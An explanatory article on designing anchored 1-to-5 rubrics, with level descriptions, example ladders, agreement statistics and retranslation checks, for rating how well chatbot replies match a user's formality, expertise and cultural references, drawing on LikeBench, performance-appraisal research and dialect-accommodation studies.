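# Anchored 1-to-5 rubrics for judging whether a chatbot matches a user's tone, expertise and cultural references

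## What an anchored rubric is and what matching a user means

An anchored rubric is a scoring guide that describes the behaviour that earns each score, often with a sample answer for each. Teachers use such guides to mark essays, employers use them to rate staff and job applicants, and AI researchers now use them to judge chatbots. Rubrics for chatbots commonly use a scale from 1 to 5 and can measure, among other things, how well a reply fits the user's tone, what they already know, and the jokes and allusions they make. The rater, who assigns the score, may be the user, another person, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that chatbots run on. An LLM used as a rater is called an LLM judge.

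Suppose a user types "my sourdough keeps coming out flat lol what am i doing wrong". One chatbot replies, "Ha, the classic pancake loaf. Your starter's probably just sleepy. If it isn't doubling within about six hours of a feed it can't lift the dough, so feed it every day this week and try again." Another replies, "A flat loaf most commonly results from insufficient starter activity. The starter should double in volume within approximately six hours of feeding. If it does not, feed it daily for one week before baking again." Both replies give the same advice, but the second reads like a manual and doesn't match the user's casual tone.

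Three people asked to rate the second reply's personalisation from 1 to 5 might all disagree. One might give it a 4 because it deals with exactly the problem the user described, another a 2 because it is stiff, and the third a 1 because it ignores the rye baking the user mentioned last week. None of them would be wrong, because the instruction doesn't specify which quality "personalisation" means or how much of it a 2 or a 4 requires. *Rating Scales and Shared Meaning*, a short note on questionnaires, makes the general point that people can only read the labels on a scale through their own understanding, so without shared definitions they use the categories in idiosyncratic ways. Adding more raters doesn't help much, since the average would still blend answers to different questions.

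### The parts of a rubric

The criterion names and defines the single quality the rater is scoring, such as formality matching. A level description states what a reply must do to earn a given score. An example reply is a sample chatbot answer shown with its score. An example ladder is a set of five example replies to the same user message, one for each score. An anchor is any description or example that defines what a score means.

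*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of how likable users find a chatbot's replies, includes rubrics with all of these parts. In its rubric for formality matching, a 5 "feels like a natural continuation of my tone and register", a 3 is "passable but a little off", and at 1 the mismatch "is jarring". The descriptions are followed by five example replies to a user who has written "I just watched 40 year old virgin movie, lmao". The reply at 5 opens with "Haha" and jokes about a scene in the film. The reply at 2 gives the film's release year and director. A short remark after each reply explains its score. The descriptions alone are fairly loose, since "a little off" has no clear limit, so graders have to depend heavily on the examples to tell the scores apart.

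A bare numeric scale has only numbers, or at most an adjective such as "good" at each point. It takes a minute to write, but each rater must then decide for themselves what each number means.

A yes/no checklist replaces the scale with small questions, such as whether the reply uses contractions and whether it avoids businesslike wording. Checklists suit facts, like whether a chatbot took account of a user's dairy allergy, and Rahman and colleagues describe most earlier tests of personalisation as scoring memory and preferences in this right-or-wrong way. But tone comes in degrees. The friendly sourdough reply passes both checks, and so would a reply with "bruh" in every sentence and nine emoji, so those checks can't tell the two apart.

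In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two replies and picks the better one. In *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, Finley (1975) noted that this method is attractive for rating employees because the rater has to consider only two people at a time. However, a ranking gives the order without the size of the differences, and the number of judgments grows fast. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs for every user message. A comparison is a sensible choice when a developer only wants to know which of two versions to release, but it doesn't show whether the better version would score high or low on a 1-to-5 rubric.

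### Where the method came from

Psychologists who study work ran into the sourdough problem decades earlier, when rating employees. On the first appraisal forms, a supervisor rated traits such as integrity or leadership by marking a point on a line labeled only with numbers or adjectives. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), decades of research found these ratings unreliable, too generous, and so closely bunched that employees looked alike, and many scholars blamed the lack of guidance.

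In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall published a remedy in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that became known as the behaviourally anchored rating scale, or BARS. The scale usually has five to nine points, with examples of things a worker might do beside them. People who know the job supply the examples and check one another's judgment of them. This is slow work. In an earlier project, researchers collected and analysed more than 3,000 incidents of good and bad conduct by military officers.

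*Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (Borman and Dunnette, 1975) tested whether anchors improve ratings. In the study, 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on three kinds of scale. One had behavioural anchors, one had the same dimensions (the appraisal word for criteria) and definitions but no anchors, and one used personality traits, also without anchors. The study measured leniency, agreement between raters, how well ratings told people apart, and "halo", the habit of letting one overall impression colour every score. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of these four measures, but the choice of scale explained no more than 5% of the variation in any of them.

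A literature review in the same year, by Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis, suggested that the method's strength may lie mainly in the dimensions its developers choose, and much less in the anchors. To build a BARS, people have to work out what good performance in a job consists of, and a plain scale that uses their list would get most of the benefit. This explanation fits the small gap between Borman and Dunnette's first two scales. It fits their third scale less well, since the trait ratings used different dimensions and still did nearly as well, though 23 raters are too few to support a firm conclusion.

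Later reviews agreed that the format of a scale has very little effect. The National Research Council reported this consensus but added that it holds only if the dimensions and the anchors are both clearly defined. It also warned that some of the comparisons were weak because the researchers had used the BARS procedure to derive the dimensions for every scale, so they had tested different ways of presenting the same content. The finding therefore doesn't justify an item like "rate personalisation from 1 to 5", which defines neither the dimension nor the anchors. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* concluded from the same disappointing comparisons that the effort should go into training raters.

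Anchors can also bias ratings. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, people watched lectures and then rated them on scales whose anchors did not represent the lecturer's overall performance. The ratings shifted towards those anchors. It made no difference whether the raters read the scale before or after watching, so the anchors probably distorted what they remembered rather than what they noticed. The risk is presumably smaller for a rater with a chatbot's reply on the screen, who has less to remember than a supervisor looking back over a year. But it would return for anyone scoring a long conversation from memory.

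An anchored scale can work less well outside the setting it was written for. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compares a scale of Smith and Kendall's type, developed in one place and used in another, with a simple numeric scale. Raters agreed slightly more often on the anchored scale and felt more confident using it, but they were less lenient and better at telling people apart on the simple one. The paper's explanation is that the new raters had not helped write the anchored scale, that some anchors didn't suit the new setting, or both. The same problems could arise when a team copies a published chatbot rubric for its own product.

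Even so, anchored scales remained in use. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) reports that in job interviews they are associated with more reliable ratings, less bias and better predictions. The appraisal research also supports using five levels. The National Research Council cites evidence that reliability stops improving beyond five categories and drops with fewer than three or more than nine.

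### What there is to match

If most of the value lies in choosing the criteria, the vague word "personalisation" needs breaking up first. Rahman and Sun's team, from Amazon and the University of California, Santa Barbara, built *LikeBench* because existing tests mostly measured whether a chatbot remembers facts about its user and applies them, and a chatbot can do both and still be tiresome to talk to. Their test has a simulated user, meaning a language model that plays a person from a written profile. It chats with the chatbot under test over ten sessions of five turns and scores every reply. The chatbot sees neither the profile nor the scores. There are seven criteria:

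- emotional adaptation: does the reply suit the user's mood?
- formality matching: does it suit how casually or formally the user writes?
- knowledge adaptation: does the explanation suit the user's background?
- reference understanding: does the chatbot catch cultural and contextual references?
- conversation length fit: is the reply a comfortable length?
- humour fit: do any jokes suit the user's taste and the situation?
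- callback: does the chatbot bring back small personal details naturally?

The rater scores each criterion from 1 to 5, or marks it NA ("not applicable") when a turn gives no basis for judging it. Averages exclude NA marks. Formality matching covers tone, knowledge adaptation covers expertise, and reference understanding covers cultural references. Emotional adaptation overlaps with formality matching because people use "tone" to mean both mood and formality.

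Formality matching means matching the user's register, which is how formal their language is. Register shows in vocabulary, grammar and the use of contractions, slang or emoji. The sourdough user's "lol" and missing capitals are casual, so the formal phrase "insufficient starter activity" doesn't match them. A reply can also be too informal. "Sure thing, let's dive in!" may be too casual for someone who writes "I should be grateful for your comments on the attached draft."

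Knowledge adaptation means fitting the depth and vocabulary of an explanation to what the user already knows. In Rahman and colleagues' example, a PhD student asks why the sky is blue and not violet. Their best reply gives the mathematical relation between a colour's wavelength and how strongly air scatters it, while their worst says little more than that blue light scatters more. For a curious ten-year-old, the simpler reply might well be better. The question itself doesn't show that a PhD student is asking, so a rater who sees only the question and the reply cannot score this criterion properly.

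Reference understanding is recognising and correctly interpreting a user's slang, joke or allusion to media or culture. In another of the printed examples, a computer science student complains about having to take philosophy and adds, "God, give this Dobby a sock!" Dobby is an enslaved house-elf in the Harry Potter books who goes free when his master unwittingly gives him a sock. The student is jokingly asking to get out of the course. A reply that only sympathises about compulsory courses gets a 1 because it misses the joke.

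A single reply can match the user on one of these qualities and miss on another, which is why they should be scored separately. One of the Dobby replies explains that the reference "suggests you're feeling stuck or forced into something", which gets the meaning roughly right but sounds like a form letter. A single score for personalisation would not show that the problem was the tone.

### Measuring whether raters agree

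Anchors are meant to ensure that different raters mean the same thing by the same number. An obvious check is how often two raters give a reply the same score, but careless raters can also agree often. If two people each give a 4 at random nine times in ten and a 3 otherwise, without reading the replies, their scores will still match about 82% of the time. An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree, and two of the common ones, kappa and alpha, correct for agreement by chance.

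Kappa, in its usual form, compares two raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce, and negative when they do worse than that. A weighted version treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha, in full Krippendorff's alpha, reads in much the same way but works for any number of raters and tolerates gaps in the scores. (Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic, for whether the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together, and papers sometimes write just "alpha" for either.)

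Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure how closely two raters' rankings of the same replies agree. Rho is the correlation between the two rankings. Tau compares the number of pairs of replies that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. It is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who is not the Kendall of Smith and Kendall. Both range from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

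The difference matters for anchored rubrics. Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho and tau are both 1, but the raters disagree on every score and unweighted kappa is below zero. A high rho is enough for deciding which chatbot did better, but it is weak evidence that the anchors worked, because raters can rank replies in the same order while giving them different scores.

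Raters can agree closely and still score the wrong thing, because they may share a bias, as the National Research Council pointed out about supervisors. To check their own rubrics, Rahman and colleagues read the chatbots' replies for five randomly chosen profiles out of fifty and reported "strong alignment" between the automatic scores and human judgment. They gave no coefficient, so we don't know how often a person and the simulated user would pick the same number.

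## Deciding what a reply should match and when to leave it unscored

Raters using the same rubric can disagree because one compares the reply with the user's latest message, another with how the user has written all along, and a third with something the user once asked for. A rubric writer has to pick one of these, or rank them, before writing any level descriptions, because the same reply could score 1 under one choice and 5 under another.

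### Three possible targets

Suppose someone has put jokes and emoji in nearly every message to a chatbot for a week. On the first day they wrote, "anything for work, keep it formal pls". Today's message is plain: "Write two lines telling my client Friday's delivery will be late." The chatbot answers, "We regret to inform you of a delay to Friday's delivery. Please accept our sincere apologies for any inconvenience."

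A rater who compares the reply with the latest message might give formality matching a 3, because the message is neutral and the reply is rather stiff. The same reply gets a 1 when compared with the user's habits, because it sounds nothing like them, and a 5 when compared with the preference the user stated.

The 5 is the right score here. A reply should match what the user wants, and the user's habits and messages are only evidence of that, so a stated preference should usually take priority over them. A stated preference can go out of date, though. If today's message had ended "keep it light, she's an old friend", that instruction would replace the old one.

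If the user hasn't stated a preference, their habits are better evidence of what a reply should match than any single message, although a first conversation may contain only one. When a message breaks with those habits, the reply should match the message instead. For example, someone who jokes all week and then writes soberly about a death in the family needs a sober reply.

Preferences also depend on the task. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people talked about stress, a nightmare and leading a team with a chatbot that had sliders for eight personality traits. Their preferred settings differed between tasks, and some kept adjusting them as they talked. A preference stated about work email is therefore weak evidence of how the same user wants to talk about a nightmare.

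Another complication is that the client will read the delivery note. If the chatbot had put "Done! Fingers crossed she takes it well" above the note, a casual register would suit that line because it would be for the user. The rubric should have raters score the chatbot's own talk separately from the text it drafts, or score only one of them.

When a chatbot edits or continues something the user wrote, its text should match the user's own voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) shows how models can fail to do this. African American English is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested favoured Standard American English. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

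### How LikeBench records what a user wants

Rahman and colleagues put the target in the simulated user's written profile, which gives one of six formality styles and one of seven styles of reference use.

| Criterion | Style | What the profile describes |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Always Formal | Polished language with everyone, no contractions or emoji |
| | Always Casual | Relaxed language with everyone, perhaps some emoji |
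| | Formal at Work | Strictly formal in professional or academic settings, relaxed in personal ones |
| | Casual with Friends | Relaxed with close friends and family, formal and polite with others |
| | Neutral Blend | A middling tone everywhere, with few emoji |
| | Code Switcher | Copies the other person's formality and emoji, neutral by default |
| References | Never References | Dislikes references and wants literal language |
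| | Enjoys Receiving | Likes other people's references but rarely makes any |
| | Enjoys Making | Makes many references and doesn't need any back |
| | Enjoys Mutual | Loves both making and receiving them |
| | Close Contacts Only | Uses and enjoys them with close friends or trusted colleagues |
| | Topic Specific | Likes them in some topics, such as casual chat, and not in others |
| | Adapts to Partner | Joins in if the other person makes them |

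The reference styles mostly separate what the user does from what the user wants in a reply. An "Enjoys Making" user fills their messages with film quotes but is content with a reply that has none. The formality styles describe only how the user writes, so the rater has to assume that the user wants the same back.

That assumption works for some styles, such as "Formal at Work", which settles the delivery note. It doesn't work for "Casual with Friends", because the profile leaves open whether a chatbot counts as a friend or an acquaintance, and the two call for opposite registers. "Code Switcher" is harder still because this user copies the chatbot. If the chatbot also copies the user, neither sets a register, and almost any consistent tone would count as a match. A team using these styles should add a sentence to each stating what the user wants to receive from a chatbot.

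The scorer for each criterion receives the user's profile, a hidden agenda for the session, the latest message and the reply. The chatbot has only the dialogue, so it can lose marks over a preference the user has not yet revealed. For example, if a "Never References" user opens with "Any tips for using Alexa?" and the chatbot includes a harmless film joke, the profile shows that the joke is unwelcome, but nothing in the dialogue does.

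A low score is fair as a measure of whether this user liked the reply, but not of how well the chatbot read the evidence. To judge that, the rater should see exactly what the chatbot saw. A team that cares about both could score a sample of replies with and without the profile. The difference would show how many marks were lost because of information the chatbot couldn't see.

The wording of the formality rubric adds to the uncertainty. The rater judges whether the reply "matches how formal or casual I was", which refers to the user's behaviour in the conversation, but the profile the rater sees may describe a different habit. Profiles also stay fixed, which Rahman and colleagues count as a limitation because a real user's tastes may shift during a conversation.

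### Mirroring a user and suiting a user

Mirroring means copying features of the user's writing, while suiting means replying in a way the user is comfortable with. The two often coincide, but a patient who describes a symptom in slang may still want the doctor to answer in plain English.

According to communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and colleagues developed, speakers adjust their language for social reasons. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory's main terms. Convergence is moving closer to the other person's way of speaking, usually to win approval. Divergence is exaggerating the differences, and maintenance is keeping one's own variety. People tend to converge towards the variety with higher status, but they may choose not to converge even when they could.

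Over-accommodation is adjusting too far, as when a user writes one "lol" and the chatbot answers with slang in every sentence. Under-accommodation is adjusting too little, as the manual-like sourdough reply does. Kou and colleagues add a separate fault, imposition, which is using a dialect with someone who writes Standard English. A rubric needs to treat all three as mismatches, which a scale from "less like the user" to "more like the user" can't do.

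To measure convergence, Kou and colleagues wrote each of 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, keeping the content the same. They also made formal and informal versions. They measured how much the replies to the dialect and standard versions of a request differed in dialect features, then divided that by how much the two versions of the request differed. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. If the requests differ by 40 percentage points and the replies by 2, the ratio is 0.05. They didn't count words that a reply copied from the request.

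In five deployed chatbots, the ratio was at most 0.053 for informal register and 0.009 for African American English. It was higher for British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and, in some chatbots, higher still for Nigerian Pidgin (0.116 to 0.502). Inability doesn't explain the low figures, because one open model, when asked to write in African American English, used the dialect's features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

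Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They had sixteen models continue dialogues from films, radio interviews and everyday conversation, and compared each continuation with the original human reply. In about 79% of comparisons the models reused the previous turn's words more than the human did, and in 62.5% they matched its length more closely. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally matched the previous turn less closely than the other models did.

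The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different features. A reply can repeat the user's words at the user's length and still sound stiff. In the human baseline, each speaker's turns resembled their own earlier turns more than the other person's. People who get along in conversation still keep their own voice, so a reply doesn't have to copy everything to earn a 5.

Rewarding copying can also backfire. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on many added examples that favoured dialect replies, it adapted more to users' dialect but overshot. Depending on the training run, its replies to users of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, contained dialect features at 1.07 to 9.47 times the user's own rate. It also began using dialect in replies to people who had written in Standard English. If developers train a chatbot on rubric scores, a rubric that rewards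 ever closer copying could cause the same problems.

The clearest evidence that users distinguish a user's style from an assistant's comes from *DialectLLM* (2026). Native speakers of six English dialects compared 100 pairs of replies per dialect, with one reply in each pair written as a user of the dialect would write and the other as an assistant would. They preferred the assistant's style in 80.65% of cases and the user's style in 4.23%. Indian English speakers praised the assistant's version for its clear grammar and lack of filler words. Both replies were in dialect, so the result doesn't show that the speakers would have preferred Standard English.

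### When speakers don't want their dialect back

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) tested whether speakers of African American English like chatbots that use it. They took 100 ready-made dialogues, 20 each from customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and social companionship. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's turns in weak, medium and strong African American English, giving nine versions to compare with a Standard English one.

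The raters were university students who had grown up around African American English, had used it for at least the past five years, and still used it often, in three or more settings. Twelve of them rated the text versions on five-point scales for qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness.

The Standard English chatbot scored best on every quality, with the largest leads in trustworthiness and in suiting its role. The strong dialect versions generally did worst. They made more than three changes per turn to imitate pronunciation, and Finch and colleagues think readers found these changes exaggerated. Raters also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt had specified a middle-aged woman.

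The result was different for speech. Eight raters heard the dialogues in synthetic voices, and they most liked the version that combined an African American voice with Standard English wording. So these listeners welcomed some similarity to themselves in the voice, but not in the wording.

Twelve students from one university is a small sample, but a much larger experiment had similar results. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. An agent suggested answers in Standard English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

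Speakers of African American English relied more on the Standard English agent than on the one that used their variety, trusted it more, found it less frustrating and preferred it. The researchers had expected people to trust and rely on the agent more when it used their variety. Queer slang speakers also relied more on the Standard English agent, but they had no significant preference overall and felt more social connection with the one that used slang, so a rule drawn from one group would have been wrong for the other.

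Neither experiment tested mirroring in the strict sense. The user in Finch and colleagues' dialogues writes Standard English, and Basoah and colleagues' agent answered quiz questions, so in both cases the dialect matched the participant's background, not anything they had written. The results show that people who speak a dialect don't necessarily want a chatbot to use it. They are weaker evidence about someone who opens a chat in African American English and would like the chatbot to use it too.

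Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, came closer to that question by asking 104 Black Americans what they wanted in seven situations. The options included always using mainstream English, always using African American English, detecting the user's variety automatically, and letting the user switch. Most answers favoured mainstream English or the switch. Respondents leaned towards mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages. Automatic detection amounts to matching the latest message or the user's habits, and a switch is a stated preference. Respondents therefore mostly ranked the targets in the order suggested in the delivery note.

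Poor imitation may explain part of the dislike. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models writing in the dialect tended towards stereotype and an oddly cheerful tone. But when Sandoval and colleagues gave models real examples to follow, 228 Black American annotators mostly judged the output about as authentic as transcribed speech, though they found one model's continuations of tweets slightly mocking.

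The safest default for a rubric is that a reply should match how relaxed or formal the user is, but not imitate dialect grammar or respelled pronunciation unless the user asks for them. A friendly, clear reply in Standard English can then score a 5 even when the user writes in dialect, while a reply that uses dialect without being asked should lose marks.

### A rule for NA

In some turns, the rater has nothing to compare the reply with. Rahman and colleagues rely on the rubric to define when a criterion is not applicable, but none of their seven printed rubrics includes such a condition, so each rater has to invent one. Two raters who would give the same scores may still disagree about which turns to score.

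A written rule could read as follows:

> Before reading the reply, check the user's message and any other evidence this rubric allows. If you find something the reply should take into account on this criterion, give a score from 1 to 5, even if the reply ignores it. If you find nothing, and the reply introduces nothing of the kind itself, write NA.

What counts as "something" differs by criterion.

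| Criterion | Usable signal | Example of NA |
|---|---|---|
| Formality matching | A sentence in the user's own words, a known habit or a stated preference | A new user pastes an error log without comment |
| Knowledge adaptation | A need for explanation, plus some evidence of what the user knows | "Thanks, that fixed it" |
| Reference understanding | Slang, a joke or an allusion | "What time is it in Lisbon?" |

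Formality will rarely be NA, because even when the user writes only "ok", the rater can judge the reply's formality against a week of the user's earlier messages. The last condition of the rule covers replies that introduce a mismatch themselves. For example, if a "Never References" user asks the time in Lisbon and gets a film joke, the rater should score the reply because the user could object to the joke.

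The rule mainly guards against marking a reply NA when it missed a signal in the message. The reply that sympathised about philosophy and ignored Dobby earned a 1, but a rater who has never heard of Dobby may see no reference and write NA. Because averages leave out NA, the chatbot's worst mistake would not lower its average. An LLM judge could easily make this error, since it may miss the same obscure references as the chatbot. Reading the reply first makes the error more likely, because a reply that ignores a joke makes the message look as if it had none.

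Whoever writes a message is best placed to decide whether it has a signal. In *LikeBench* the simulated user writes the messages, and the format for session agendas already includes a list of the criteria each session tests. The sample agenda with the Dobby line lists emotional adaptation and reference understanding. A test designer could also label each scripted message before any chatbot answers it, so that every chatbot is scored on the same turns.

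The author of a recorded chat message usually can't be asked what the reply should match. Someone who sees the message and the earlier conversation, but not the reply, can decide instead, and should look up any phrase they don't recognise. If they still can't tell, they should write NA with "can't tell" beside it, and keep "no signal" for messages that give no sign of what to match. The raters need more context or a different background if "can't tell" is common, and the test needs different messages if many are marked "no signal".

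## Writing the level descriptions and example replies

Once a team has decided what a reply should match, it can write the scale using the procedure Smith and Kendall devised for rating employees, which needs few changes for chatbots. The team collects real replies that fit their users well or badly, sorts them by criterion, describes what a reply does at each level, and writes an example for each level. People who had no part in the writing then receive the examples in shuffled order and try to match each one to its level, a step Smith and Kendall called retranslation.

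### Collecting and sorting real replies

In *Beyond Happy Hour*, Phillips, Baxter and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 15 years of building anchored scales for the US military and advise against starting from manuals. A manual describes competent work, so it helps with the middle of a scale but provides almost nothing for the ends. Instead, they interview people who have watched others do the job well and badly. They interview four to six people for a narrow task and 20 to 24 for something as broad as leadership in the Navy.

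A company's style guide serves as the chatbot's manual. In *Developing Behavior-Based Rating Scales for Performance Assessments*, Paul, Graef and Saathoff (2012) suggest asking experts to recall a time when a worker did a really good, mediocre or bad job and describe what it looked like. For a tone rubric, the people to interview are users, who could describe a reply that made them wince.

The example replies should come from chatbots like the ones under test. Phillips and colleagues built a scale from interviews with people serving in military units, then used it at a school. Students in the entry-level class averaged between 1 and 1.5, so the scale was no use for telling them apart. A chatbot team could easily make the opposite mistake by taking its examples of 1s and 2s from a crude old system, in which case every current chatbot will score 4 or 5.

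Replies used as examples should be kept out of the set that raters will score. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, the anchors that skewed ratings described moments that had happened in the lectures. A rater who recognises one line of a conversation from the rubric may base the score for the whole conversation on that line.

Next, the team puts each reply under the criterion it illustrates best and drops those that illustrate two equally well. For example, "We apologise for any inconvenience caused by the passing of your cat" is both too formal and cold, so including it would make formality matching harder to distinguish from emotional adaptation.

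### Describing the levels

Paul and colleagues distinguish scales that describe behaviour in general terms from scales that give only specific examples, and they recommend against the latter. The behaviour being rated will hardly ever match an example exactly, so the rater has to guess whether someone who did one thing would also do the other. General descriptions can be too vague, like *LikeBench*'s "a little off". A chatbot rubric can include both, using the description to set the rule and the example to illustrate it. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* also recommends having a plan for unclear cases. A simple one is to give the lower score whenever a reply falls between two levels.

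All five level descriptions should cover the same aspect of the reply. If level 2 is for a chatbot that "rarely" uses a relaxed tone and level 4 is for one whose relaxed tone is "convincing", the scale switches from frequency to quality, and a reply that is often relaxed but never convincing has no score. Phillips and colleagues similarly advise that each level should either add something to the level below or replace one behaviour with a better one, using the same terms throughout. They also prefer the words that practitioners use, including slang, to academic ones. For a tone rubric, "sounds like a form letter" probably works better than "exhibits excessive register elevation".

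### Tests for a sound ladder

A set of five example replies can look convincing and still teach raters the wrong thing. Five tests catch most of the trouble.

The example replies for a criterion should differ only on that criterion. Suppose a user asks in slang how to unblock a sink. If the example at 5 is relaxed and suggests a plunger, while the example at 1 is stiff and suggests calling a plumber, a rater may learn to reward the advice instead of the tone. *LikeBench*'s formality ladder has the same fault, since its example replies differ in content as well as tone.

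*Length and factual accuracy stay constant across the example replies.* *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well chatbots play assigned characters, gives five example replies for a novelist choosing books in a library. From score 1 to score 5, they have 18, 20, 20, 22 and 30 words, so a rater could get the order nearly right by counting words. Differences in accuracy can also mislead raters. If the lowest-scored example for expertise says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, it deserves a low score for being false, and raters don't learn how to score a true explanation pitched at the wrong reader.

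Each level description should require one thing. Phillips and colleagues call "and" dangerous in a level description. If a 4 "uses contractions and picks up the user's joke", a rater who sees contractions but no joke can't tell whether to give the reply a 4. If a level must list several behaviours, Paul and colleagues recommend stating whether raters need to see all of them or any one.

In a good rubric, neighbouring levels differ by something a rater can point to. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) uses a rubric to score whether a reply is consistent with a speaker's personality. A 2 is "more inconsistent than consistent" and a 4 is the reverse, so two raters can notice the same flaws and still disagree about whether the reply is a 2 or a 4. A 3 is "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain", so a half-right reply gets the same score as one the rater can't decide about.

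*Too much and too little get separate marks.* A casual user receives one reply that reads like a legal notice and another with "bruh" in every sentence. Both score 2, so the developer can't tell from the scores whether to make the chatbot more casual or more formal. The rater can fix this by adding a letter to any score below 5, such as F for too formal and C for too casual.

### A ladder that passes

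The example replies below are for a user who has stated no preference, usually writes casually, and asks, "hey can i freeze leftover rice, made way too much lol". The replies differ only in formality.

| Score | Most formal feature | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Chatty words, such as "yep" | Yep, that works. Cool it quickly, chuck it in small bags, and when you're reheating it, add a little water and make sure it's steaming. |
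| 4 F | Plain everyday words | Yes, that works. Cool it quickly, put it in small bags, and when you're reheating it, add a little water and make sure it's steaming. |
| 3 F | Uncontracted forms, such as "it is" | Yes, that works. Cool it quickly, put it in small bags, and when you are reheating it, add a little water and make sure it is steaming. |
| 2 F | Formal words, such as "ensure" | Yes, that is acceptable. Cool it promptly, place it in small bags, and when you are reheating it, add a little water and ensure it is steaming. |
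| 1 F | Impersonal instructions, such as "should be cooled" | Yes, that is acceptable. The rice should be cooled promptly, placed in small bags and, for reheating, combined with a little water and heated until it is steaming. |

To score a new reply, the rater starts at the bottom row, works up, and stops at the first row whose feature appears at least twice, so a single "it is" doesn't lower the score by two points. If none of the bottom three rows applies, the reply gets a 5 if it contains something chatty and a 4 if it doesn't. The "at least twice" rule suits replies of a few sentences. A team that scores long answers would need to count per paragraph instead.

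All five examples give the same advice in the same order, and each step changes one kind of feature. They are 25 to 28 words long, and the formal ones are slightly longer because "it is" takes more words than "it's".

The ladder covers only replies that are too formal. Replies to a casual user can also be too casual ("Yooo rice legend!!"), and these need their own examples, marked C.

Rubric writers can check the five example replies by having people rank them again for a different user. If that user writes, "I should be grateful to know whether cooked rice may be frozen", the order should roughly reverse. If people still put "Yep" at the top, they are scoring friendliness or clarity rather than fit.

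The weakest distinction is probably between levels 4 and 3, where only two contractions change. The writer of a ladder can't judge whether readers notice the difference, which is why the next step is needed.

### Retranslation

The name comes from a way of checking translations, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the text back into the original language. Here the sorters receive the definitions of the criteria, the level descriptions, the user's message and any evidence of the target that the rubric allows. They see the example replies one at a time, mixed with replies from other ladders, in a different random order for each sorter. For each reply, they decide which criterion it illustrates and what score it deserves.

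Sorters should be free to use a score twice or not at all. Ranking five replies from worst to best tests only their order. If all five deserved scores between 3 and 5, sorters could rank them perfectly without revealing that the reply labeled "1" deserves a higher score.

Paul and colleagues recommend a fresh group of experts for this job. *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) also gives a case for using ordinary people, drawn from the psychologists Anderson and Gerbing. They had people sort questionnaire items under definitions, and wanted those people to resemble the questionnaire's eventual respondents. By that reasoning, casual chatbot users should sort the examples for a ladder meant for casual users. A ladder about explanations for PhD students needs sorters who can follow the explanations, and one about film quotes needs sorters who know the films.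 If an LLM judge will do the scoring, it should sort the examples too.

Colquitt and colleagues set out two measures of success. The first is the share of sorters who chose the right criterion. The second takes the number who chose the right criterion, subtracts the number who chose the most popular wrong one, and divides by the total number of sorters. If 14 of 20 sorters correctly put a reply under formality matching, the first measure is 14/20, or 0.70. If the other six all chose emotional adaptation, the second is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.40, and the reply probably mixes tone with mood. If the six split evenly among three other criteria, the second is (14 − 2)/20, or 0.60, which looks more like carelessness.

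Builders of anchored scales commonly discard an example if the share of sorters who match it to its intended criterion falls below a cutoff, usually set between 50% and 75%. A 50% cutoff is too lenient because the other half may all have chosen the same rival criterion, while at 75% no rival can have more than a quarter of the votes. A reasonable approach is therefore to recruit about 20 sorters, as Anderson and Gerbing did for each of their two groups. The team would keep an example if at least 15 sorters match it to its criterion and at least 15 give it its intended score, with most of the other scores one point away. Even with only 20 sorters, 15 correct answers make it very likely that more than half of similar people would also answer correctly. The team should rewrite any example that fails and test it on new sorters.

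Agreement on scores needs its own threshold. In *The scalability of behavioral expectation scales as a function of developmental criteria*, Kafry, Zedeck and Jacobs gave 48 undergraduates a randomly ordered checklist of examples from scales for rating university teachers. The researchers checked whether the examples formed a ladder, in which a teacher who reaches a high rung has also reached the lower ones. The scales came closer to this when the researchers kept only examples that judges scored similarly. The percentage of judges who had assigned an example back to its original criterion made no difference.

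A common rule is to keep an example if the standard deviation of its scores is below 1.5. This rule is nearly useless on a five-level scale. If 20 sorters split evenly, with four choosing each score, the standard deviation is only about 1.45, so the example passes.

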